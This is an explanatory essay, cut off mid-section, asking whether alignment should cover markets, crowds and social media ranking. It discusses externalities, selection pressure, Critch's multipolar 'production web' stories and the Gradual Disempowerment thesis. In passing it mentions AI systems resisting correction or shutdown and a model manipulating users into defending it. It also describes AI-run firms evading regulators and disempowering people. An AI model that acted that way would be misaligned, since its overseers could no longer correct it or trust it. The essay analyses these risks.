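# Whether alignment must extend to markets, crowds and social media platforms

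## What aligning a system without a mind would mean

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Most of it concerns one system at a time, such as a chatbot, a robot or a program that writes code. Some researchers think alignment must extend to markets, crowds and social media platforms, because these also push the world towards particular results, sometimes bad ones, even though no single mind chooses them. Others reply that a market isn't the kind of thing anyone could align, or that economists and legislators are already responsible for it.

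The results in dispute are emergent, meaning that the parts produce them by interacting, but none of the parts chose or designed them. Even simple arithmetic can produce an emergent result.

### A market, a crowd and a platform

Suppose a town has coal-fired brick kilns. The kiln owners, their workers and suppliers, and the builders who buy the bricks all take part in the brick market, but the smoke drifts over residents who don't. A lot of bricks costs £40 to make and does £20 of damage to people downwind. One builder would pay up to £100 for a lot, the next £99, the next £98 and so on, and competition among the kilns holds the price at £40. Every builder who values a lot at more than £40 buys one, so the market sells 60 lots and the builders gain £1,830 in total (60 + 59 + 58, and so on down to 1). The smoke costs the town £1,200, so the net gain is £630. If the price included the damage,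 it would be £60, only 40 lots would sell, and the net gain would be £820.

The market settles at 60 lots anyway. If one kiln burns down, the price rises for a while, the other owners fire more bricks, and sales gradually return to 60. Nobody wrote down 60 lots as an objective, let alone the smoke. A kiln owner may have a written profit target, but it covers only one kiln.

The damage from the smoke is an externality: a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction.

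Now suppose the residents are deciding whether the smoke is dangerous. Anyone who talks or listens takes part. Each person gives some weight to what the neighbours seem to believe, so views tend to cluster, and where they cluster may depend on who happened to speak early. This result is less definite than the 60 lots, because the crowd tends towards agreement, or towards two or three camps, but not towards any particular opinion, and again nobody has written the result down.

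In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a similar example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people walk in front along the way, but the group still ends up in the same place. Critch adds that it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it, and the same can be true of a settled local opinion. But unlike the walkers, who have a restaurant in mind, a crowd can arrive at an opinion that nobody had in mind when the talking started.

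A social media platform is more complicated, because it has two layers and only one of them has a written objective.

The layer with the objective is the ranking algorithm, the software that decides which posts a user sees and in what order. Twitter (now X) released part of its code in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes this as the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. For each user and post, the software estimates the probability p of each of several actions, such as liking or replying, multiplies each probability by a fixed weight w, and adds up:

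score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Taken at face value, Twitter's weights made a like worth half a retweet and a reply worth 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A reply that the post's author then answered was worth 75 retweets.

Weights like these strongly affect ranking. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, the post scores 0.087, counting only those three actions. A post with respective chances of 2%, 1% and 2% scores 0.56, so it ranks far higher even though the user is five times less likely to like it.

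X has since rebuilt the system. It published new code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). xAI's accompanying *X algorithm* says that a model based on Grok, xAI's language model, now predicts the engagement probabilities, and that the engineers have removed every hand-built feature. The final score is still a weighted combination of the predictions, a rule xAI kept in a later version of the document. So the objective is still written down, even though engineers no longer specify by hand what the predictions should be based on.

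The other layer is the network of users, creators and advertisers. Creators notice which posts travel and make more of them. Advertisers pay for attention, and users stay partly because the people they know have stayed. No one has written an objective for this network as a whole, and you can't predict its behaviour from the formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of Twitter's boost for paying subscribers. A post's score affects its reach through a feedback loop between users and software, so the boost might multiply a subscriber's reach by less than two or more than four, depending on the user and the tweet. Only Twitter could know the actual effect, and only if it had run the experiment.

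People do make choices on a platform, since the company picks the weights. An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, traces the harms of recommender systems to product design choices by firms that face no serious competitive threats. The legal scholar Huq (2025) likewise places the big platforms in one of the most concentrated markets in the United States, and attributes the concentration to barriers to entry and network effects (a service becomes more useful to each user as others join). It is therefore easier to find someone to hold responsible for a platform than for a market or a crowd. Platforms also matter to a growing number of people. Huq reports that 18% of Americans named social media as their preferred source of news in 2024, six points more than the year before.

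### Aligned with whom, and by what measure

Alignment, in the broad sense, is how closely the results a system produces, or tries to produce, match what some specified people want or value. What a system produces can easily differ from what it tries to produce.

Many AI researchers use "alignment" only to describe what a system is trying to do. Paul Christiano, who did much to establish this usage, said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do, and misaligned if it isn't. On this definition an aligned system can still fail, just as a loyal assistant can misunderstand an instruction.

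Christiano's intent alignment is hard to apply to the brick market. Anyone who calls the market misaligned in this narrow sense first has to show that it tries to do something, and it's hard to say what in the market would count as trying. The alternative is to use the broad sense and judge the market by its effects, in this case £1,200 of damage. Both approaches are reasonable, but it's a mistake to establish misalignment in the broad sense and then draw conclusions that need the narrow one, for example that the market will resist correction as a scheming AI system might.

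Both senses need a principal, the person or group on whose behalf a system acts. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a complex system can be aligned only relative to a particular principal, since it can serve one well and another badly at the same time. He separates "shareholders", who are directly involved in building, running, profiting from or using a system, from "stakeholders", whose lives it affects whether or not they had any part in it. He expects the most serious failures where these are different people. This is the case in the brick town, where the builders and kiln owners get what they wanted while the residents downwind breathe the smoke.

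In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effect on anyone else. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They point out that Christiano's definition mentions only an operator, so it allows for one who wants something harmful to others.

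Their best illustration is a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. In one version of the story Mark is dismayed. He gave the system too narrow a goal, and the failure is one of direct alignment. In another version he learns about the polarisation and carries on. Now the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The software and its effects can be identical in both versions. (Korinek and Balwit stipulate the polarisation for the sake of the example. Whether real feeds cause it is a question for experiments.)

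Korinek and Balwit consider a system socially aligned when the balance of its good and bad effects is the one society would choose. Some externalities can remain, as in the brick town, where 40 lots still make smoke. They also allow that society often has no settled view. With three people and three options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is general. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ordering, in which a system violates social alignment when it makes a choice that contradicts what people broadly agree on. Where people disagree, the standard does not rank the options. I think this is a real limit on the idea, because much of what people dispute about social media lacks broad agreement.

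Their distinction between direct and social alignment needs some stretching to cover all the cases, because they wrote it for AI systems, which have operators. A ranking algorithm's operator is the company, so one can ask about both kinds of alignment. The brick market and the crowd have no operator, so direct alignment doesn't apply, and one can ask only how well the results suit the people who live with them.

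Once the principal is settled, someone still has to choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants, such as clicks, replies or profit. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing. The aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from arrest records. These reflect where police have been as much as where crimes occur. Police then send more patrols to places with more past arrests, the patrols lead to more arrests, and the new data seems to confirm the forecast.

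Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. A reply may be decent evidence that a reader found a post worth reading, as long as no one is chasing replies. If a platform's ranking software gives a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, creators have a reason to provoke replies by any means, including being wrong on purpose. The pressure on the measure can therefore come at once from the software that ranks posts by it and from people who have worked out how the software ranks them.

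### Three questions that travel as one

"Must alignment extend to markets and platforms?" sounds like a single question, but people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

One question is whether a market, crowd or social media platform is an outcome-directed process, meaning that it tends towards a certain kind of result and returns to it after a disturbance, whether or not anyone intends that result. A second question is whether it is an agent, which is a stricter condition. One can predict an agent's behaviour well by ascribing goals to it, and the agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A third question is whether changing the system is part of alignment work or somebody else's job.

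One can consistently call a system outcome-directed and deny that it is an agent. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after every nudge, and would do so even if reaching the bottom destroyed it. The brick market is another example. Sales return to 60 lots after a kiln burns down because each builder weighs the price of bricks against their use for them, and each kiln owner weighs it against the cost of making them. The goals that let us predict this belong to the builders and kiln owners. Some further argument might show that attributing a goal to the market itself predicts its behaviour even better, but the return to 60 lots does not show this.

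Critch takes roughly this view of the multi-agent processes that worry him. He thinks they are robust and looks for the control loops that keep them going, but says that treating them as agents would confuse more than it would help. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (posting as tkgilbert), who contributed to the idea, emphasizes roles. To explain where a market is heading, he would check whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before considering what any particular firm may do.

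Korinek and Balwit use a lower standard for agency. They call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, which includes companies, universities and governments. They accept that the boundary then shifts with context, so that a robot is an agent while it is working but a piece of metal when someone recycles it. Formal definitions of agency try to be stricter. It helps to know which standard a writer is using before agreeing or disagreeing that a market is an agent.

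Neither answer settles whose job it is to change the system. A tax of £20 a lot would bring brick sales down from 60 to 40, and one can favour the tax without thinking it has anything to do with AI alignment. One can also deny that the market is an agent and still think alignment researchers should study it, because AI systems will be trading in it. The dispute is partly over a word, but there is also real disagreement about whether methods and worries carry over from one kind of system to the other. Tristan Trim, on his page *Tristan's Projects*, proposes a common theory of "outcome influencing systems" that would cover thermostats, people, organisations, market dynamics and future AI. A commenter there objected that plenty of such systems are perfectly safe, and that the problem is powerful deep-learning models in particular. Trim replied that the models are dangerous in the way an explosive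 is, once they become a component of something larger.

There are four main positions on these questions. The most sweeping is that markets and platforms are already misaligned optimisers, with tendencies that can work against the interests of the people who make them up. Critch and those who agree with him want to change the competitive pressures that drive harmful processes, and see no need to call those processes agents. Others would align individual AI systems first, because people whose AI systems reliably do what they want will be better able to handle everything else. Still others hold that a market should have no goal, because it exists to let people with different goals get along without agreeing on one.

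## The case that markets and platforms are already misaligned optimisers

Some people think that corporations, markets and platforms have long done the kind of damage that AI researchers fear from misaligned optimisers. An optimiser is a system that keeps pushing some quantity up, such as profit or clicks. If that quantity differs from what people want, a powerful optimiser can do great damage without malice.

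### Corporations as slow AIs

A standard illustration of the fear of runaway AI is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up everything people care about to make more. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross compared corporations to such machines in his 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*. According to Boing Boing (2017), he thinks corporations are "slow AIs" that show what happens when people build something to pursue one kind of growth ahead of every moral consideration. He suspects that technology billionaires who dread runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally run. The education writer Punya Mishra (2025) says in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* that the comparison made him rethink how AI and corporations are related.

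Ted Chiang, also a science-fiction writer, made a similar argument in an essay the same year. He had found it odd that the AIs in these stories could solve any problem but never asked whether what they were doing was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them can ask that question, he added, but capitalism doesn't reward them for asking. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about global risks, extends the idea from single companies to the whole financial system.

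Owocki (2026) gives a more detailed version in *Aligned Economic Systems*, an article for Gitcoin, which runs grant programmes for public goods on the Ethereum blockchain. He calls the global economy a superintelligence because it processes more information than anyone can follow, pursues its objective relentlessly, resists redirection and produces results that nobody designed. He matches known failures of AI systems to failures of the economy. In reward hacking, for example, an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A company can likewise raise its profits by leaving other people to suffer the harm from its pollution, as the brick kilns do.

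This parallel is good, but others are weaker. Owocki says the economy optimises for three different things: GDP growth, shareholder returns and short-term profit. Competition can favour profitable firms without anyone intending it, but GDP matters mainly because politicians and voters have decided to watch it, and it is a bad choice of proxy. In Owocki's own example, a country clears its forests, sells the timber and counts the cost of cleaning up towards GDP, which rises while the country gets poorer.

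He also compares fossil-fuel companies that spend heavily to delay climate policy to an AI system that isn't corrigible, meaning that it won't let people correct it or switch it off. But the executives of those companies know what a climate law would cost them, and they pay lobbyists to stop it. This ordinary pursuit of their own interests makes the economy harder to change, but it doesn't show that the economy itself is trying to avoid change.

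Owocki grants that the economy has no desires, but argues that it behaves as though it wanted high returns because its structure keeps selecting for the behaviour that produces them. The analogy depends on this claim, and economists had worked out the mechanism long before anyone applied it to AI.

### How selection gives a process a direction

In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), the economist Armen Alchian challenged the usual assumption that firms maximise profit. When the future is uncertain, he argued, no firm can know which action will be most profitable, so "maximise profit" is no guide to what an owner should do. Economists can still predict what sort of firms they will find, because only firms that make money survive, whatever their owners were thinking. A surviving firm need not be good at its business, only better than its actual competitors.

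Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, because everyone else will have run out of fuel. The travellers still moving were lucky, though they may look far-sighted. If someone now moves the petrol to a different road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again and the traffic shifts, although nobody has changed their mind about where to go.

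This is selection pressure, in which some variants grow or survive at the expense of others, so the population changes without anyone deciding that it should. It can work through differences in growth alone, even if no firm fails.

Suppose that a tenth of a growing country's bricks come from kilns without filters on their chimneys. These kilns save money and reinvest it, so their output grows 5% a year. Kilns with filters grow 3% a year. After t years, the share of bricks that come from unfiltered kilns is

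share = (0.1 × 1.05ᵗ) ÷ (0.1 × 1.05ᵗ + 0.9 × 1.03ᵗ)

The share is about 23% after 50 years, 43% after 100, 50% after 114 and 84% after 200. Nobody chose this result, and it doesn't require any owner to remove a filter, copy a rival or even know that the other kind of kiln exists. The filtered kilns never shrink, so their owners may think they are doing well throughout.

The industry's total output will also grow faster over time, from 3.2% in the first year, when most kilns have filters, to about 4.7% a year after two centuries. Each kiln's output still grows at the same rate as before, though someone who saw only the totals might conclude that brickmakers had learnt to try harder.

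The example assumes that a kiln without a filter never gets one, and that going without remains an advantage. Those are strong assumptions over two hundred years, since a new law or a cheaper filter could end the process at any point. I'd therefore be wary of using selection among firms to explain anything that happened quickly, unless the firms were also copying each other. Alchian thought that imitation and trial and error work alongside survival.

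Selection on a social media platform could be much faster. If accounts that provoke people gained followers at 5% a week, against 3% for other accounts, the same arithmetic would take them from a tenth of all followers to 84% in under four years. Creators also copy whatever seems to work, which would speed up the shift. The arithmetic assumes that provocative accounts grow faster, which would have to be measured.

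Selection also doesn't inherently favour harmful results. If customers paid extra for clean bricks, the filtered kilns might be the ones growing at 5%, and the same process would clean up the industry. The worry is harm to people whose wishes don't affect growth, such as the residents downwind. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" describes this kind of competition, which rewards whoever gives up some other value to get ahead.

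Unlike the misaligned AI of the thought experiments, selection does not resist correction. Suppose that after 200 years a tax on smoke swaps the two growth rates. The unfiltered kilns' share starts to fall at once, though it takes 150 years to get back to 23%. The owners of those kilns may well oppose the tax, and because they make 84% of the bricks when it begins, they will have plenty of money for lobbyists. People who want to realign the industry therefore have to plan for slow change, which calls for patience or a bigger tax, and for opponents who can anticipate the tax and lobby against it.

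### How good a model of superintelligence is a corporation?

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, accepts much of the analogy. He thinks a corporation is more or less an agent, and is generally intelligent because the people in it are, but he doubts that it is superintelligent. A company can design a better rocket than any single engineer could, but it does this by combining specialists who each work at a human level. The company is therefore unusually broad in its abilities, without necessarily being better than the best person at any one task. Adding people helps less when a task can't be divided. The chess champion Garry Kasparov, for example, once won a game against a large crowd cooperating over the internet.

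Miles also simulated a group picking the best of its members' ideas, which vary in quality around an average of 100. The best idea from 100 people scores about 125, and the best from 1,000 people about 135, so ten times as many people add only ten points. (With the standard deviation of 20 he mentions, the scores should be nearer 150 and 165, but the returns still diminish.) He points out that real companies would do worse, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and someone has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that expert commentators took for a mistake. A company playing Go would probably have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it.

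A company can do a huge amount of work by having many people work at once, but it can't react faster than the people whose decisions it has to wait for. Miles thinks this limit is a big part of why governments, which are also slow, can control corporations at all. Software might be able to do a lot of work and also react quickly.

The people inside a corporation also limit what it can do. They can refuse an order, quit or talk to a journalist, and their interests often conflict, so a large company would struggle to keep a serious conspiracy secret. Copies of one AI system might not have this difficulty. Some institutions are also fairly obedient. Congress told the US Federal Reserve to aim for maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed does so, imperfectly, within legal limits. If an AI system with the same powers behaved as well, many people would say its developers had made great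 progress on alignment.

I think Miles is right about corporations, but selection weakens one of his points. Inside a company, someone has to recognise a good idea before the company will use it, but in a market an idea can spread because the firms that happened to try it grew, even if nobody understood why it worked, as with Alchian's travellers. A market can arrive at practices that no manager would have approved in advance. Someone still has to try them first, and sorting the good from the bad may take decades, so the market falls far short of AlphaGo. Miles also assumes, to keep the comparison simple, that corporations don't use AI. The more decisions companies hand to AI systems, the less the limits he describes apply to them.

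People who accept the analogy disagree about what it implies. *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, a post on an online forum, starts from premises much like Owocki's but reaches a reassuring conclusion. It argues that markets already have four properties that are the usual reasons for thinking AI might destroy humanity. They are superintelligent, in the sense that they are easily better at producing goods and services than people who aren't organised. They improve themselves exponentially, since world GDP grows exponentially. They are hard to align, as pollution and monopolies show. Nobody fully understands how they work; for example, no one person knows how to make a pencil from scratch, yet pencils are cheap. Since people have survived centuries of markets, the post concludes that these four properties aren't enough to make something an existential threat.

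This argument is valid but offers little comfort. Markets have so far needed people as workers and customers, which limits how badly things can go for people in general. A sufficiently capable AI system might need neither. The same difference undermines the opposite argument, that AI will do damage because markets do. If "superintelligence" covers everything that outproduces a disorganised crowd, we learn very little about how dangerous a system is by calling it superintelligent.

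The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who studies how ideas and now chatbot personas spread from person to person, thinks people are prone both to see optimisation where there isn't any and to miss it where there is. One of his examples is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that some users became attached to and fought to keep. Selection offers a simple explanation. People share and defend the personas they grow fond of, so those personas last longer, whether or not the model has any plan. Kulveit thinks a model could want to survive and manipulate its users into defending it, but that this mostly isn't what happened here.

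His warning applies to markets as well. After 200 years the brick industry might look like the work of a conspiracy against filters, but the growth rates explain it completely. One way to tell the difference is to look at timing. A strategist who expects a smoke tax will act before the tax arrives, whereas the shares of the two kinds of kiln change only once the tax has altered how fast they grow. (Formal tests of agency use a related idea.)

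### Outcome influencing systems

Tristan Trim's theory of outcome influencing systems is broader than any of these analogies. He defines such a system as anything that uses its capabilities to influence the world towards outcomes that suit its preferences. Capabilities include skill, access to resources and versatility. Preferences must be encoded somewhere in the physical system, as the position of a thermostat's dial encodes its target temperature.

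Trim chose these words to avoid some familiar arguments. People who ask whether a market is intelligent tend to end up debating what intelligence is, and the terms "optimiser" and "agent" lead to similar disputes. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, for example, but AI researchers say it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so. Trim replies that this hardly matters if you care about the water. He suspects that large social groups are optimisers, but he would rather skip the question and ask what they push the world towards and whether people should want that.

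I think the most useful part of the theory is preference independence, the idea that being part of a system doesn't mean the system serves you. *Tristan's Projects* gives the example of an employee who works hard for an organisation that is making the employee's job unnecessary. So the fact that a market consists of people doesn't show that it is aligned with them.

Trim considers markets very capable and rather well aligned, with some important exceptions. He thinks Stalin's planned economy was less capable and tragically misaligned, even though people designed it deliberately and with good intentions. In his view, more capable systems need to be better aligned. A thermostat can do so little that a crude setting is good enough, but a system that can reshape a country needs a far more exact description of what people want.

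Trim hopes that if researchers could classify these systems and work out which properties go together, results from one field might carry over to another, and knowledge of well-understood systems might eventually help with AI. He also hopes that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will show how to separate a system's preferences from its capabilities. He says that he has made little progress on the classification and is the project's only contributor. He has invited people to find flaws serious enough for him to abandon the project, and has openly wondered whether he is too attached to the idea.

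In *Ball+Gravity has a Downhill Preference*, Trim argues that a ball together with gravity has a preference for rolling downhill, and he means this to be the same kind of thing as a human preference. He then asks how the ball's preference differs from its capability to roll downhill, admits that he is confused, and says the two may be the same. If they are, his definition has only one part where it was supposed to have two, and saying that the ball prefers the bottom of the hill means only that it will roll there.

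One forum user wondered whether Trim's definition applies to so many things that it starts to lose its meaning. Another advised him to treat the idea as a hypothesis about how to do research, and to promote it only once it had produced results. A third found the term clunky and thought it would have caught on already if people needed it, but agreed with Trim that processes which steer towards consequences are a central worry in both people and AI. Trim replies that he would rather start with a definition that is too broad and then study the differences between the things it covers. He also raises a harder problem, which is that someone could draw a line around any part of the world and say that it prefers to do whatever it does. He calls this clearly nonsense, but would like to be able to explain more precisely why.

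A narrower definition can explain it. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. This is close to what I have called an outcome-directed process. The definition rules out the bottle cap, which doesn't screw itself back on, and most of the arbitrary regions that worry Trim. It also lets us test whether a market is an optimising system. If someone disturbs the brick market and sales don't return to 60 lots, the market wasn't an optimising system with that target. Trim's theory doesn't yet allow a comparable test, because one could describe whatever sales did next as the market's preference.

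Trim could fairly reply that the narrower definition leaves out things that matter. The unfiltered kilns' share rises from 10% to 84% only while their advantage lasts, and if the advantage disappears halfway, the share stays where it is. But selection already explains that case, and the things to check are whether firms or accounts that do harm grow faster than the rest, by how much, and for how long. Where they do, a market or platform can get steadily worse for the people around it without anyone intending it, and it is reasonable to call it misaligned in the broad sense. A market can be misaligned in this sense without being superintelligent or having preferences.

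## The case for changing competitive pressures without calling them agents

When harmful firms grow faster than harmless ones, shutting down one harmful firm does little good, because another can take over its customers. Andrew Critch expects that stopping a single actor would likewise do little to prevent many dangers from AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he tells several stories in which humanity dies out, though no single person, company or machine causes it. He wants researchers to study the pressures these stories have in common.

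### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

Critch calls such a process robust because it carries on after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. A process can have one property without the other. For example, a village choir may be robust enough to survive decades of quarrels and bad winters but still fold when its conductor retires, because it depends on that one person.

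These processes aren't always harmful. Critch approves of a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market-like competition to find ways of regulating AI, since it could protect society whoever won.

Critch also offers a rough definition for readers who want to call these processes agents. A process that runs on several agents could count as another agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. The walkers would qualify. He still advises against calling such processes agents because it would cause confusion. He gives no examples, but people who hear a market called an agent might well expect it to resist correction as a scheming AI system would.

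### The production web

Critch's main story starts with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several companies use it to build software that analyzes a firm's cash flow and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly, so they automate most of their own jobs. Firms that don't adopt the software fall behind, and it spreads to nearly every industry.

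The most automated firms make deals faster than the rest and begin to trade with each other. Together they cover materials, property, construction and utilities, and some have robots that can build almost anything. Eventually the group, which Critch calls the production web, needs nothing from outside firms. One firm in the group develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

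At first people do well, because the web sells them many cheap goods. Each firm roughly tries to maximise production in its industry, but its exact objectives are encoded in large neural networks that nobody can read. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the web is serving people or merely keeping them content. Competition lawyers have no case, because they would need to show harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The web then uses up or ruins things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

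Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In the fastest version, a company releases programs that negotiate deals in a new digital currency. Within a year these programs are giving away houses, and early in the second year they are covering the Earth with factories.

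Critch wrote all the endings, so their agreement isn't evidence about the real world, but the variants make his claim more precise. A law against software managers would stop the first version but not the second, and better banks would only change how the same outcome comes about. He suggests that if you find the stories easy to imagine, it's probably because the competitive forces behind them seem realistic.

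One reader who admired the essay doubted this, objecting that the stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, whereas big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. The objection is fair, but how much it matters depends on how big an advantage automation gives. Suppose automated firms produce 1% of output and other firms grow 3% a year. If the automated firms grow 5% a year, they take about 240 years to reach half of output. If they grow 30% a year, they take about 20. Slow-moving companies and angry customers might easily hold back the slower process, but they would have much less time to hold back the faster one. Critch does not estimate which is more likely.

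Another reader thought the essay a distraction, because the biggest problems do involve agents. (Paul Christiano, who debated the point with Critch, would also rather start with individual AI systems.)

### Control loops and mechanism design

Critch thinks any robust process probably has a control loop, which detects departures from some course and corrects them, as a thermostat does. In the production web, the loop is competition. A firm that keeps its human managers loses business to faster rivals until it automates or shrinks. The same loop operates on engineers and bankers, so you can predict that machines will replace people without knowing which people they will replace first.

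Critch allows that one could also describe the disaster as the combined result of what many agents did. He compares the two descriptions to chemistry and biology, which both apply to the human body, but he notes that the descriptions suggest different remedies. Someone who focuses on the agents will try to give each one a strong aversion to pushing people aside, while someone who focuses on the process will try to reduce competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

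Another of his stories shows why the first may not be enough. Two countries each build a system to detect an attack, and each promises to answer any attack with annihilation. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, one of them malfunctions, and everyone dies. In the other, human officers decide, but they have orders to retaliate and the faulty system misinforms them, so everyone still dies. Better sensors would help, but the danger also comes from the policy of answering threats with threats. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe call this structural risk because it comes from the relationship between the parties, who in this case deeply distrust each other and have no way to back down.

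Critch names two other forerunners. In "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. He answers "Moloch", the name of an ancient god, meaning that nobody in particular does. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* is about how societies get stuck in bad arrangements despite attempts to change them.

Suppose there are 20 brick kilns, and their owners live downwind along with everyone else. The smoke from each kiln costs every owner £1 a day, and a filter costs £5 a day to run. Each owner loses £20 a day if no kiln has a filter, but only £5 if they all do. An owner who fits a filter alone pays £5 to avoid £1 of smoke, so nobody does it. All 20 can hate the smoke and keep making it, and selling a kiln to a kinder owner changes little unless that owner is willing to lose money.

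A charge of more than £4 a day on kilns without filters would solve the problem by making a filter the cheaper choice for every owner, whatever the others did. This is mechanism design, which means writing rules that lead people pursuing their own interests to produce a chosen result. Critch considers avoiding harmful processes a mechanism design problem. A good rule works no matter who carries out the steps of a process, which is necessary if almost anyone can.

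Someone still has to impose the charge. In Critch's version with the adaptable banks, governments try to but fail because countries compete with each other. The same difficulty then arises between countries, where there may be nobody to write the rules. Critch thinks the problems are tractable but doesn't try to prove it, and he admits that more work is needed to say how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

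### Why institutions have served people so far

Critch's stories don't explain why economies have so far treated people fairly well despite competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want partly because people steer them on purpose, such as by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems have needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI removes that need, the paper argues, people could slowly lose their influence over all three, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

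The economy is the simplest case. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms pay wages, workers spend them, and firms learn from that spending what to make. That is why someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee, even though most of the people who helped produce it were acting in their own interest. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into others. AI might be able to do the new tasks as well, in which case wages would mostly disappear and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

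Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with AI. An AI system can work around the clock, and copying it is much cheaper than training another person. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but face few equivalents for software. And if students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will study it, and firms will then need AI to do their accounts.

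They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before but control a shrinking share of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to buy necessities because demand from machines has raised the price of land and energy. This could happen even while incomes rise. If a family spends half its income on rent and energy, and its income doubles while those prices quadruple, rent and energy will take everything it earns.

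States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could reduce this dependence. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper, and one with automated surveillance and weapons has less reason to fear them. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, and perhaps what the existing laws mean.

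Their argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on. Useful ones, such as recipes and money, tend to spread because they help the communities that adopt them. Harmful ones can spread too, but the harm they do to their followers limits how far. A creed that forbids planting crops won't last long, because its followers will starve. An AI system doesn't need food, so it could keep promoting that creed. It could also try out new slogans and conspiracy theories much faster than people learn to resist them.

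An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so it entered the text on which companies trained later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading. Sydney shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another through public text, but it doesn't show that culture can spread without people.

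### How the three systems affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and voters can influence each other for harm as easily as for good, so we can't rely on the state to correct the economy or on voters to correct the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

A correction can move the problem somewhere else. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. That solves the problem of lost wages, but citizens now depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit complains that people answer each part of the disempowerment argument by pointing to a different institution. They expect the state to make up for the economy and culture to restrain the state, and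 if culture seems to be in trouble, they expect the economy or the state to help. He accepts that each answer is reasonable by itself, but says that together they overlook a common cause, which is that all three institutions would need people less.

In his review of the paper, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson asked why the three systems wouldn't keep each other good, given that they start out good. Links between systems can amplify a change in either direction, so the links alone aren't evidence that things will get worse. The paper's argument therefore depends on the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need people, and most of the support for that claim is historical.

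### How strong is the historical evidence?

The best-known evidence comes from rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources and so need less from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say such governments become more independent of their people. Citizens who pay no tax participate less in politics, and the state can use its revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

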